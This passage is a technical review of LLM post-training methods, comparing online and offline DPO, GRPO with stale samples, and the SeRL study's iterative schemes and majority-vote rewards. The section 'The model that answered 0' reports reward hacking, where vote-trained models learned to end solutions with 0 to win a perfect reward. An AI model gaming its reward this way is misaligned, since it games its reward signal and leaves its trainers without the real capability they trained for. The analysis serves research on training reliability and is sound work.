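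Other results suggest that larger groups work better when problems are few. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 answers on 7B models and found that 32 gave the lowest test loss for a given number of distinct problems, although small groups did better on a small compute budget. In the Meta runs, going from four answers to eight raised GRPO's MATH-500 score from 55.7% to 58.1%, and going to twelve gave no further gain.

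### A thousand prompts

The mathematics runs provide little evidence about scarce data because they drew on about 260,000 problems. When refreshes were 100 updates apart, the model worked through 6,400 problems between them, or 2.5% of the set. With only 500 problems and the same batch size of 64, it would go through the whole set almost 13 times between refreshes.

The same study's instruction-following experiment is the closest it comes to a small-data test. It used 1,000 chat prompts for 1,500 updates, so each prompt was used about 48 times. A separate reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the replies. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2, whose win rates are adjusted for length, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

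| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh every update | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refresh every update | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO again gained about half as much as fully online DPO. Every run here kept its reference model fixed, so the gap can't be due to a moving reference. Comparisons among the methods that sampled fresh answers are less clear. GRPO came last of these on one benchmark and first on the other, and sampling new answers every 10 updates lowered the Arena-Hard score by seven points but barely lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score.

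Sampling new answers every 100 updates worked well in mathematics but was too unstable to use in the chat runs, where it would have meant about three passes through the prompts between refreshes. That fits the idea that smaller datasets need shorter intervals, but the chat runs also used a different $\beta$, a different epsilon and a learned reward, so the instability could have another cause.

Sampling new answers often doesn't make up for a scorer that measures the wrong thing. Fully online DPO on the chat prompts alone lowered MATH-500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat prompts and maths problems, each with its own scorer, brought it to 57.3%.

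Even freshly sampled answers can become too alike to learn from when there are very few prompts. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO learned nothing from 30 safety prompts, each revisited about 80 times, and began to learn only with 1,000. The paper suggests that most groups of answers had become uniform, but it did not measure how many had.

### Old pairs and new mistakes

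The simplest explanation for the offline gap is that stored pairs record the mistakes of an earlier version of the model. Suppose a model solves a problem 25% of the time, makes an algebra slip 60% of the time and misreads the question 15% of the time. Four in five of its wrong answers contain the slip, so four in five of the stored pairs teach the model to avoid it. If training removes the slip and leaves the other two outcomes in the same proportion, the model is right 62.5% of the time and misreads the question 37.5% of the time. Misreading is now its only mistake, but only one stored pair in five addresses it. If new pairs were sampled from the updated model, they would all address misreading.

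This account is intuitive, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, show that it is incomplete when the scores come from a learned reward model. They compare two routes from the same preference pairs. The offline route fits the language model to the pairs directly, as DPO does. The online route first fits a reward model $\hat r$ to the pairs and then trains the language model on fresh answers to maximise

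$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]+H(\pi)$$

where the entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how varied the answers are. The best model for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{\hat r}$. Suppose the reward model can express exactly those rewards that are the log-probabilities of some language model $\pi'$. Then $e^{\hat r}$ is just $\pi'$, and the second stage returns the model that direct fitting would have found. Fresh sampling gains nothing.

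The theorem assumes that the two kinds of model can express the same rewards and that both are fitted exactly. A second version covers DPO with a reference model, if the language model can also represent the ideal solution.

In practice, a gap remains between online and offline training. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise text both ways, using the same preference pairs, starting checkpoint, loss and settings. The online models won more comparisons, even though the reward model that scored their new summaries was trained on no additional human judgements. A second pass of offline DPO didn't close the gap. Nearly tripling the prompts for online training barely widened it, which counts against the idea that extra samples just make optimisation easier. The gap stayed at 10 to 12 points as they reduced the amount of preference data.

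The favoured explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple judge can be learned from few examples, and training against it restricts the search to language models that do well by a simple standard. If so, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing, and two tests supported this. With two-word summaries, the online route gained about one point. With a score that counts words shared in order with a human-written summary, it gained nothing, because a judge that contains the human summary could output it directly.

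Mathematics with labels is at the other extreme. Solving a problem can take pages of reasoning, but a line of code can check the final number, and the checker needs no training. By this reasoning, fresh sampling should help a good deal even with few labels. Swamy and colleagues did not test that case.

### Better labels without fresh answers

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, also credit the separate reward model. Their method, DP3O, samples no new answers. It fits a reward model to the stored pairs, then trains with a version of the DPO loss that softens the all-or-nothing label using the reward model's estimate, such as an 80% chance that the first answer is better.

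In a controlled test on chat data with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average win rates were:

| Method | Clean labels (%) | 45% of labels flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 41.2 | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 61.8 | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 72.7 | 11.3 |

With clean labels, DP3O closed half of the gap between offline DPO and the third round of iterative DPO, in 1.55 hours of training instead of 2.67. The paper calls DP3O and iterative DPO comparable, but half of the gap remains, and iterative DPO's freshly sampled answers are an obvious possible explanation.

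When nearly half the labels were flipped, iterative DPO got worse in every round. Each round used an inaccurate reward model to score a new set of answers, as happens when a model judges its own answers. Offline DPO, which uses no reward model, degraded less.

In the mathematics runs, online DPO did better than offline DPO, although the same program checked the answers for both. Softer labels can't explain this gap, because the program's check makes it certain that the correct answer is the better one, and when that probability is 1, the DP3O loss becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

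### GRPO on old answers

Tian and colleagues found that stale answers also hurt GRPO, as we would expect if staleness were the whole problem. They trained five models for 4,096 updates, sampling new answers either every 4 updates or every 1,024, which is only four times in the run. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 4 to 9 points lower with the less frequent sampling.

The clipping rule caused much of the damage. Over 1,024 updates, the model soon used up the 20% change that the rule allows, and more and more of the data stopped having any effect. Loosening the limits restored fast early learning, but training later collapsed. Training kept lowering the probability of the same old wrong answers until the model would never have produced their opening words, yet it continued to adjust the words that followed.

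Their fix loosens the limits and discards a wrong answer once any of its tokens falls below about a ten-thousandth of its original probability.

| Starting model | Every 4 updates | Every 1,024 | Every 1,024, repaired loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 |
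| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 |

(Figures are average accuracy in percent. Tian and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by their benchmark scores.)

With the repaired loss, refreshing the answers four times worked as well as refreshing them about a thousand times on four of the five models. It also made training 1.5 times as fast on average, because the computers switched less often between generating and training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B generated all its answers at the start, as in offline DPO, GRPO still reached 45.7%. It reached 46.1% with two sets of answers, 48.0% with four and 47.3% with eight. Most of the benefit came from the first few refreshes, which is encouraging for methods that train in rounds, though these runs used about 40,000 problems.

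### Answers the model never writes

Sampling fresh answers more often does not help when the model almost never produces a good one. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier theory showing that online DPO learns only from answers that the current model tends to give. If the starting model gives a good answer a tiny probability, finding it can take a number of rounds that grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks. GRPO also samples its answers from the current model and has the same limit. One way round it is to add human-written solutions, as Pang and colleagues did on GSM8K.

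## The experiment that set two iterative schemes against ground-truth reinforcement learning

The SeRL study (Fang et al., NeurIPS 2025) compared two iterative DPO schemes with reinforcement learning on ground-truth rewards, using the same models and tests. It mainly aimed to promote a fourth scheme, also called SeRL, and to find out whether 500 seed problems and majority votes could match reinforcement learning on a full labelled dataset. The other three were baselines, and the paper explains their results only briefly.

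### What each scheme did

The starting models were Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The seed problems came from the 7,500 training problems of MATH, sampled evenly across its difficulty levels.

| Scheme | Problems | Scorer | Update | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-GT | 7,500 from MATH | reference answer | Reinforce++ | one pass |
| I-RPO | the same 7,500 | reference answer | DPO with an NLL term | three rounds |
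| SR-DPO | 7,500 generated per round | rubric grading | DPO | three rounds |
| SeRL | generated at every step | majority vote | Reinforce++ | three rounds of 100 steps |

Only SR-DPO and SeRL worked from the 500 seed problems. RL-GT and I-RPO had all 7,500 problems and their labels, so the gap between those two doesn't show how either would perform with only 500. The schemes also received different amounts of training.

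I-RPO and SR-DPO both sampled four answers per problem and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest. For SR-DPO, Fang and colleagues rewrote the five-point rubric because the original, meant for general prompts, worked badly on mathematics. Under the new rubric, a solution earns its first point for using a relevant concept, its fourth for fully accurate calculations and its fifth for good presentation. A solution with a small error can still get three points.

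### How SeRL writes and filters problems

To get a new problem, SeRL shows the model eight examples, two from the seed set and six that the model wrote earlier. It discards any new problem that is worded too much like an existing one, has fewer than 3 or more than 150 words, or mentions something like a picture or a graph.

The model then writes 16 answers to each remaining problem. SeRL keeps the problem only if the most common answer has between 20% and 80% of the votes, which means 4 to 12 of the 16. If six answers are 24 and the other ten are scattered, the problem stays and those six answers get a reward of 1, whether or not 24 is correct. Prasad and colleagues had required at least half the votes. Training does not use the reference answers to the seed problems.

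Fang and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rate the problems out of five. The generated problems averaged 3.5 to 3.6, and the MATH training set averaged 3.8. These ratings suggest that the generated problems are of reasonable quality, but they don't establish that each one has a well-defined answer.

### Results

The table gives accuracy in percent. Cells with three figures give the results for rounds one, two and three. TabMWP is a set of word problems that come with tables of data.

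| Scheme | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, TabMWP | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, TabMWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47.6 | 46.4 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| RL-GT | 49.7 | 69.9 | 74.8 | 72.7 |
| I-RPO | 44.0, 42.9, 42.5 | 58.9, 58.2, 52.2 | 71.4, 74.0, 72.8 | 71.6, 73.7, 71.4 |
| SR-DPO | 42.4, 38.3, 32.7 | 42.0, 34.1, 29.5 | 72.6, 73.8, 71.6 | 80.7, 78.7, 72.7 |
| SeRL | 48.6, 50.4, 52.6 | 68.4, 72.3, 70.6 | 74.2, 74.8, 75.8 | 77.0, 80.1, 79.4 |

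On Llama, SR-DPO got worse in every round and finished 14.9 points below the untrained model on MATH-500. I-RPO finished 5.1 points below, with most of the loss in the first round. But its TabMWP score stayed above the starting point, and its score on ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, rose from 84.6% to 87.6%. The losses were on MATH-500, the hardest MATH problems and university-level mathematics.

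SeRL overtook RL-GT on Llama in the second round. By then SeRL had trained for longer, since RL-GT stopped after one pass. RL-GT stayed ahead on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects besides mathematics, with 36.1% against 35.1% for SeRL's third round.

The Qwen results are much closer together. All the MATH-500 scores lie between 71.4% and 75.8%, and RL-GT gained only 0.6 points. On TabMWP, RL-GT lowered the score by 2.8 points, while SR-DPO's first round raised it by 5.2. By the third round, however, SR-DPO had fallen below its starting score. SR-DPO's average over the study's five mathematics tests was higher than I-RPO's in every round, even though SR-DPO had no reference answers.

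The TabMWP results warrant some caution. Ground-truth training on MATH raised Llama's TabMWP score by 23.5 points but its MATH-500 score by only 2.1, even though MATH-500 has the same kind of problem as the training set. Some of the TabMWP gain probably came from the model learning to present its final answer in the expected form.

### Inaccurate grades and SR-DPO

Fang and colleagues attribute SR-DPO's decline on Llama to bad grading. To check this, they sampled 16 answers to each MATH-500 problem, scored them in different ways and measured the cosine similarity between the scores and the ground-truth rewards, where 1 would be a perfect match. On Llama, the similarity was 0.75 for majority votes and 0.17 for rubric grades. Rubric grades matched the ground truth better on Qwen, where SR-DPO also did better.

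The published error sizes suggest that rewards in this test were +1 or −1. If so, cosine similarity is the share of answers on which two scorers agree minus the share on which they disagree, so a similarity of 0.75 means they agree on about 87% of answers. The conversion is only rough for rubric grades, which have more than two levels, but a similarity of 0.17 corresponds to about 58% agreement, which is not much better than guessing.

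Votes are probably less accurate on the problems that SeRL trains on. When the model solves a problem 16 times out of 16, the vote matches the truth, which raises the average similarity, but SeRL's filter removes such problems because their answers agree too much.

This is good evidence that SR-DPO trained Llama on nearly random preferences. But that can't fully explain the weak DPO results, because I-RPO used reference answers and its MATH-500 score still fell. On Qwen, the scheme with the less accurate scores did better on average. Something else in the DPO runs, such as the loss, the number of samples or the learning rate, must have hurt performance.

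### The NLL term and I-RPO

Fang and colleagues blame I-RPO's results on the NLL term, which they think made the model overfit the chosen answers. They didn't run I-RPO without the term, so this hypothesis is untested.

Another of their experiments offers some support. They gave Llama supervised training on its own correct answers, which amounts to using only the NLL loss. Its MATH-500 score fell from 47.6% to 44.6%, close to the 44.0% after I-RPO's first round. Supervised training on solutions from a stronger mathematics model raised the score to 49.0%. So training on its own solutions harmed this model, even though their final answers were correct.

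That doesn't show how much harm a smaller amount does alongside DPO training. In the three-round Gemma runs by Xiong and colleagues, the term lowered each benchmark score by about two points. A similar drop here would explain less than half of I-RPO's loss on Llama.

The timing doesn't fully fit overfitting either, since overfitting should get worse over the rounds. Llama's TabMWP score may show this pattern, but 3.6 of the 5.1 points Llama lost on MATH-500 were lost in the first round, and Qwen scored higher after the second and third rounds than after the first. Too large a learning rate or a poor choice of pairs could produce an early drop like Llama's, and the study varied neither.

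### Votes in place of reference answers

The DPO schemes differ from RL-GT in several ways. Fang and colleagues also ran a control, RL-MV, that changes only the reward. Like RL-GT, it uses reinforcement learning for one pass over the same 7,500 MATH problems, but it rewards agreement with the majority vote instead of the reference answer. On MATH-500, Llama scored 49.8% with votes and 49.7% with reference answers, and Qwen scored 75.4% and 74.8%. Training on votes matched or beat training on reference answers on the other four mathematics tests, except on ASDiv with Llama, where it scored 0.3 points lower.

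RL-MV did as well as RL-GT without any labels, so access to 7,500 labels brought no measurable benefit in this setting. I-RPO had the same labels as RL-GT and did worse. Both results undercut the explanation that RL-GT beat the DPO schemes in the main table because it had better scores.

Comparing SeRL with RL-MV also gives an idea of how much performance is lost by generating problems instead of collecting them. Llama's average score on the five tests was 54.6% after one pass of RL-MV over real problems, 52.8% after SeRL's first round and 54.7% after its second. The generated problems were somewhat less useful, and about one more round made up the difference.

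Other teams have since compared the two scorers using GRPO. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; again a different Zhang) trained the same Llama model on the 7,500 MATH problems. *Co-rewarding* also used DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy in percent.

| Study | Model | Training set | Untrained | Reference answers | Votes |
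|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 47.6 | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 44.4 | 47.5 | 48.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH | 39.2 | 47.0 | 46.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | DAPO-14k | 39.2 | 49.4 | 42.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 49.2 | 75.1 | 71.0 |
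| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | 72.4 | 82.6 | 79.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | DAPO-14k | 72.4 | 86.6 | 78.6 |

All three studies show the near-tie on Llama with MATH, but it doesn't extend to the other settings. With DAPO-14k, training with votes scored 6.6 points below training with reference answers on Llama and 8.0 points below on Qwen3-8B-Base. Reference answers also led by 4.1 points on Qwen2.5-7B, which in the table is the base version, not the instruction-trained one used in the SeRL study. Absolute scores aren't comparable across studies because they report different untrained scores for the same model.

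Vote-based rewards mostly matched ground-truth rewards where ground-truth training gained little. When RL-GT adds only two points, or 0.6 as on Qwen, a better scorer can make almost no measurable difference. The SeRL study also has no run with a random or format-only reward, so we can't tell how much of even that small gain depended on the answers being right.

Chen and colleagues also used a separate language model's verdicts as the reward for GRPO. Llama then reached 47.4% on MATH-500, about the same as with votes or reference answers. Judging answers with a language model can therefore work for training this Llama model, provided the judge is good enough. But because the experiment used both an outside judge and GRPO, it can't show which of them SR-DPO needed.

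### The model that answered 0

SeRL's difficulty filter was essential. When Fang and colleagues removed it, Llama's average reward kept rising, but its MATH-500 accuracy dropped sharply after about 100 steps. The model had learned to end its solutions with 0, which earned a perfect vote reward. For example, when asked to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates, it correctly worked out $(3, \pi/2)$ but then gave 0 as its final answer.

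Other papers report the same failure. In *Co-rewarding*, a model trained on votes calculated that 109 + 33 = 142 and then answered 0. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports it in Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science problems. In one solution, the model calculated the correct mass of sucrose, 68.4 grams, and then answered 0.

A proposition in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025), which shares authors with the SeRL paper, explains why a model trained on votes settles on its most likely answer to each problem, right or wrong. Settling on the same answer for every problem is a further but easy step, because ending with the answer 0 works on any problem and requires no mathematics.

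Fang and colleagues attribute the collapse to problems that are too hard. On such a problem, serious attempts produce many different wrong answers, so 0 might win the vote with only three of 16 responses. SeRL's lower limit removes these problems because three of 16 is less than 20%. The upper limit blocks the end state, in which all the answers agree. Reinforce++, unlike GRPO, can still reinforce answers that all agree. The experiment removed both limits together, so it doesn't show which one prevented the collapse.

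Neither limit checks whether an answer is right. If 0 had 5 of the 16 votes and no other answer had more, SeRL would keep the problem and reward the responses that answered 0, even if 0 was wrong. The filter can therefore slow the spread of a faulty answering pattern but may not stop it.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the role of filtering more directly. Their model wrote short Python programs and then predicted their output. In the filtered runs, a program could enter the training set only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With this filter, a model trained on agreement among its own answers went from about 14% accuracy to 67%. Without the filter, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the rewards came from running the programs, because the training set filled with programs whose output was ambiguous.

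That supports the idea that filtering matters at least as much as the reward. But Pu and colleagues filtered by running the code, which provides evidence from outside the model. SeRL has no such check for word problems and relies on the model's agreement with itself. The difference could be serious. In the Python experiment, letting through 5% of the failing programs raised the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy from 0.16 to 0.44, although test accuracy held up until a much larger share got through.

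### More rounds and other algorithms

SeRL stopped improving after the third round. In rounds four to six, Llama scored 52.7%, 52.1% and 52.0% on MATH-500, and Qwen scored 75.4%, 76.0% and 76.1%. Llama's average score across all five tests had already levelled off by the second round.

Fang and colleagues attribute this to a ceiling on pass@1. Training on votes teaches the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting, so pass@1 can rise only as far as the earlier Maj@k. Raising Maj@k would raise the ceiling, but Maj@16 on MATH-500 did not rise steadily over the rounds. Models trained with TTRL had exceeded the ceiling, so it isn't strict, but the flat Maj@16 curve shows that this kind of progress had run out here.

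The lead over RL-GT also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. The table shows SeRL's MATH-500 scores on Llama. RLOO is another algorithm that compares different answers to the same problem.

| Algorithm | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce++ | 48.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| RLOO | 49.1 | 49.2 | 51.7 |
| GRPO | 50.4 | 49.2 | 48.6 |

With GRPO, SeRL had the highest accuracy at first, then got worse and finished below RL-GT's 49.7%. Fang and colleagues observed that GRPO and RLOO moved the model away from its starting point faster than Reinforce++ did, and suggest that this led to over-optimisation. After three rounds, the choice of algorithm made a difference of 4.0 points, more than the 2.9 points by which SeRL with Reinforce++ beat RL-GT. Reinforcement learning can therefore also lose accuracy over several rounds, so the declines of I-RPO and SR-DPO don't by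 themselves prove a fault specific to DPO.

### A test in medicine

Fang and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. SeRL started from 500 of the questions, while RL-GT trained on the full labelled set of about 10,200. The results are in percent.

| Model | Training | MedQA | PubMedQA | NephSAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 53.4 | 54.4 | 24.2 |
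| Llama | RL-GT | 57.2 | 55.0 | 26.1 |
| Llama | SeRL | 56.9 | 55.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen | None | 58.2 | 32.1 | 29.5 |
| Qwen | RL-GT | 59.4 | 33.1 | 31.2 |
| Qwen | SeRL | 59.1 | 34.8 | 30.9 |

(PubMedQA asks about biomedical research and NephSAP about kidney medicine.)

In medicine, which depends more on knowledge than on calculation, SeRL's results were again close to RL-GT's. But neither method gained more than four points on any test, so their results would probably have been close even if one method's scoring was much better than the other's. The medical results do not include I-RPO or SR-DPO, so the study's evidence on iterative DPO comes only from models trained on mathematics.

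## Where that experiment was unfair

The most informative comparison in the SeRL study is between RL-GT and I-RPO, because both learned from the same 7,500 reference answers. Averaged over the five mathematics tests, RL-GT was 8.1 points ahead of I-RPO on Llama and 2.6 points ahead on Qwen. But the two methods differed in much more than how they used scores to update the model, and some of the other differences could explain part of RL-GT's lead.

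Conditions that only limit how much a scheme can learn, such as too few training pairs, could explain a small gain. They can't easily explain why Llama scored lower on MATH-500 after I-RPO than before it, so something in the training must have harmed the model.

### Labels and problems

RL-GT and I-RPO had the same labels, so the gap between them can't be due to labels. SR-DPO had no labels, but RL-MV, the control that used majority votes, also had none and did as well as RL-GT. The lack of labels therefore need not have hurt SR-DPO much if its own scores had been good enough.

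No scheme was trained using only the reference answers to the 500 seed problems, so the study offers little guidance to someone choosing a loop with only 500 labels. Those runs would have needed no new labels, since the seed problems came from MATH and already had reference answers. They would also have needed little compute. In batches of 16, one pass over 500 problems takes about 31 batches, and 15 passes would take about as many batches as one pass over the full set.

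Mathematics was also still a familiar subject for the model, despite the restricted seed set. Fang and colleagues describe Qwen as already extensively fine-tuned on MATH data, and they use this to explain why more training on MATH did little to improve its MMLU-Pro score. A model with that background can write sensible new problems from 500 examples, and its votes are often right. The problems and votes would probably both be worse in a field the model had little training in. The setting therefore favours SeRL, and it may have left RL-GT little to gain on Qwen.

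The schemes also chose their problems differently. SeRL drops problems on which the model's answers agree too much or too little, while RL-GT and I-RPO used the MATH training set unfiltered. With 16 problems per batch, SeRL trains on about 1,600 problems in 100 steps. Fang and colleagues estimate that 100 steps use up roughly 7,500 generated problems, which implies that the filters reject nearly four in five. Since Pu and colleagues found that the choice of problems can matter more than the accuracy of the reward, filtering could give SeRL an advantage over RL-GT. It doesn't affect the gap between RL-GT and I-RPO. SR-DPO generated its problems the same way as SeRL, but it isn't clear whether it also filtered them by agreement, which relies on 16 answers per problem.

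### Four answers or sixteen

I-RPO and SR-DPO sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems, or 30,000 per round. SeRL sampled 16 per problem, or 120,000 for the same number of problems. Fang and colleagues don't report how many answers RL-GT sampled. If it used SeRL's settings, it graded 120,000 answers in its single pass, compared with I-RPO's 90,000 over three rounds. If it sampled four per problem, it graded 30,000.

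The number matters because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong yields no preference pair. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers include both kinds is

$$P(\text{usable})=1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

| Success rate on the problem | 4 answers | 16 answers | 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 8% | 28% | 45% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 81% | 96% |
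| 25% or 75% | 68% | 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99% | over 99% |

(The last column matches the original Iterative RPO experiments on GSM8K.)

Four answers are nearly enough for problems of medium difficulty, but they leave most hard and easy problems unusable. The effect on a whole training set depends on how success rates vary between problems. Suppose they are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with an average of 50%, close to Llama's accuracy on MATH-500. The averages of $p^n$ and $(1-p)^n$ are then both $1/(n+1)$, so the usable share is $1-2/(n+1)$, which is 60% with four answers and 88% with sixteen. Real success rates probably cluster nearer the extremes, which would lower both figures.

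I-RPO makes at most one pair per problem, so at 60% it would get about 4,500 pairs per round. Pang and colleagues had at least 55,000 pairs per round from a training set of the same size.

The formula understates how much RL-GT could learn from, because Reinforce++ compares rewards across the whole batch and so gets some signal even from groups whose answers all get the same reward. The formula doesn't apply to SR-DPO, since rubric grades have more than two levels. With SR-DPO, a noisy judge creates pairs by accident. If a judge gave every answer two, three or four points at random, all four grades would match in only one group out of 27. SR-DPO would then get a pair from 96% of problems, but those pairs would carry no information about quality.

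The smaller samples probably lowered I-RPO's score, but not by eight points. Doubling the samples to 12 per problem raised Xiong and colleagues' score on MATH by only two points, and sampling more didn't raise it further. A problem that yields no pair also leaves the model unchanged. Having few pairs could do harm if the model trained on them many times, but the paper also omits the number of passes over each round's pairs.

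### Refreshes and passes

One pass over 7,500 problems in batches of 16 takes about 469 batches, and a new version of the model answers each batch. I-RPO and SR-DPO switched to a new model only once per round. The table compares the total training in each scheme's run, assuming RL-GT used SeRL's settings.

| | RL-GT | I-RPO | SR-DPO | SeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes or rounds | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
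| Models that generated answers | 469 | 3 | 3 | 300 |
| Answers generated | 120,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | up to 360,000 |
| Answers used in updates | 120,000 | up to 45,000 | up to 45,000 | 76,800 |

(SeRL's third figure is an upper limit because some of its filters can reject a problem before the model answers it.)

RL-GT's answers may have been slightly less fresh than the table suggests. SeRL's settings also give a training batch size of 16. If that counts answers instead of problems, the 256 answers from each batch of problems supplied 16 updates in a row, and the last update used answers from a model 15 updates old. Even so, RL-GT's answers were much fresher than I-RPO's late in a round.

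Frequently refreshing the training answers favours RL-GT and could explain part of its lead, since it roughly doubled DPO's gains in the mathematics runs by Lanchantin and colleagues. But DPO gained 6.3 points on MATH-500 in those runs even without refreshes, while I-RPO dropped 5.1 points on Llama with two refreshes after its first set of answers. The models and datasets differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but stale answers alone are unlikely to have caused I-RPO's drop.

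The DPO schemes had an advantage because they got three rounds, while RL-GT got one pass. We can remove this difference by comparing RL-GT with I-RPO's first round. The table gives averages over the five mathematics tests.

| Model | Untrained | RL-GT | I-RPO, round 1 | I-RPO, round 2 | I-RPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 47.3 | 53.8 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 45.7 |
| Qwen | 69.3 | 69.6 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 67.0 |

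After the same number of passes, RL-GT led by 6.0 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. I-RPO's average on Llama barely changed in the second round and fell in the third, so the final gap on Llama was wider partly because of the decision to keep training. After each of the first two rounds, I-RPO's average was slightly above the untrained model's, because a gain of about 12 points on TabMWP outweighed losses on three other tests.

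RL-GT might have improved with more passes, which would have widened its lead over I-RPO. That possibility also weakens the claim that SeRL matched ground-truth training. However, SeRL's three rounds used fewer answers in updates than RL-GT's one pass: 76,800 compared with 120,000, by the count above. SeRL also overtook RL-GT's average on Llama after only 200 steps. SeRL did do more sampling, which it used to find problems of suitable difficulty.

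### Tuning

Fang and colleagues list training settings only for SeRL, including a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and a KL coefficient of $10^{-4}$. They don't give the learning rate, $\beta$, batch size or NLL weight for the DPO schemes. Any of these could matter a great deal. For example, Xiong and colleagues' model collapsed at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but trained well at less than half that.

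The experiment also used a reduced version of I-RPO. Pang and colleagues tuned both loss weights and used held-out problems to decide when to stop each round, but Fang and colleagues describe no tuning or checkpoint selection for I-RPO.

Failing to select checkpoints may have been the most harmful omission. MATH-500 contains the same kind of problem as the training set, so the researchers could have held out 1,000 training problems and measured the relevant accuracy with a standard error of about 1.6 points. A five-point fall would probably have been visible, and they could then have stopped earlier or tried a smaller learning rate. This would have kept the damaged model out of the results, though it wouldn't have shown what caused the damage.

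SR-DPO sampled four answers per problem, as the original self-rewarding method did, but it seems to have left out much of the rest of that method. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to grade and averaged three gradings of each answer. A fixed 70-billion-parameter chat model wrote the new prompts. To decide when to stop early, they saved a checkpoint every 200 steps and had Claude 2 compare its answers with the previous checkpoint's on 253 validation prompts. Fang and colleagues mention a new grading prompt for mathematics, but they don't mention training the model to grade, averaging gradings or stopping early.

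The Llama and Qwen models had already learned to follow instructions, and Yuan and colleagues say that judge training isn't strictly necessary. But it raised their 70B model's agreement with human rankings by more than 13 points, and a 3B model probably starts as a weaker judge. SR-DPO's collapse on Llama is therefore evidence against letting a 3B model grade its own mathematics without judge training, but it's poor evidence against DPO, since reinforcement learning with the same grades might have collapsed too.

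Fang and colleagues also tried more options for reinforcement learning than for DPO. They tested SeRL with three algorithms and chose Reinforce++, which had the best overall results, for their main experiments, citing its stability. They tested each DPO scheme in only one configuration. A later version of the paper adds supervised controls, three more rounds of SeRL, the medical experiment and comparisons with other self-judged rewards, but no new settings for I-RPO or SR-DPO.

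Poor tuning is the unfair condition that could most easily explain why I-RPO lost on Llama. The cause could also be the NLL term or some other property of DPO training on this model, either of which would be a real weakness of the method. A few runs with different learning rates, each with and without the NLL term, would have done much to distinguish these explanations.

### How large a gap has to be

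Fang and colleagues report one accuracy per model and test, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its score on $N$ randomly chosen problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}$$

At 50% accuracy on 500 problems, the standard error of a score is 2.2 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points if the errors are independent. The table applies this to MATH-500, using the last round of each scheme that ran in rounds.

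| Model | Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | RL-GT above SR-DPO | 17.0 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama | RL-GT above I-RPO | 7.2 | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama | Untrained above I-RPO | 5.1 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama | SeRL above RL-GT | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama | RL-GT above untrained | 2.1 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen | RL-GT above SR-DPO | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen | RL-GT above I-RPO | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

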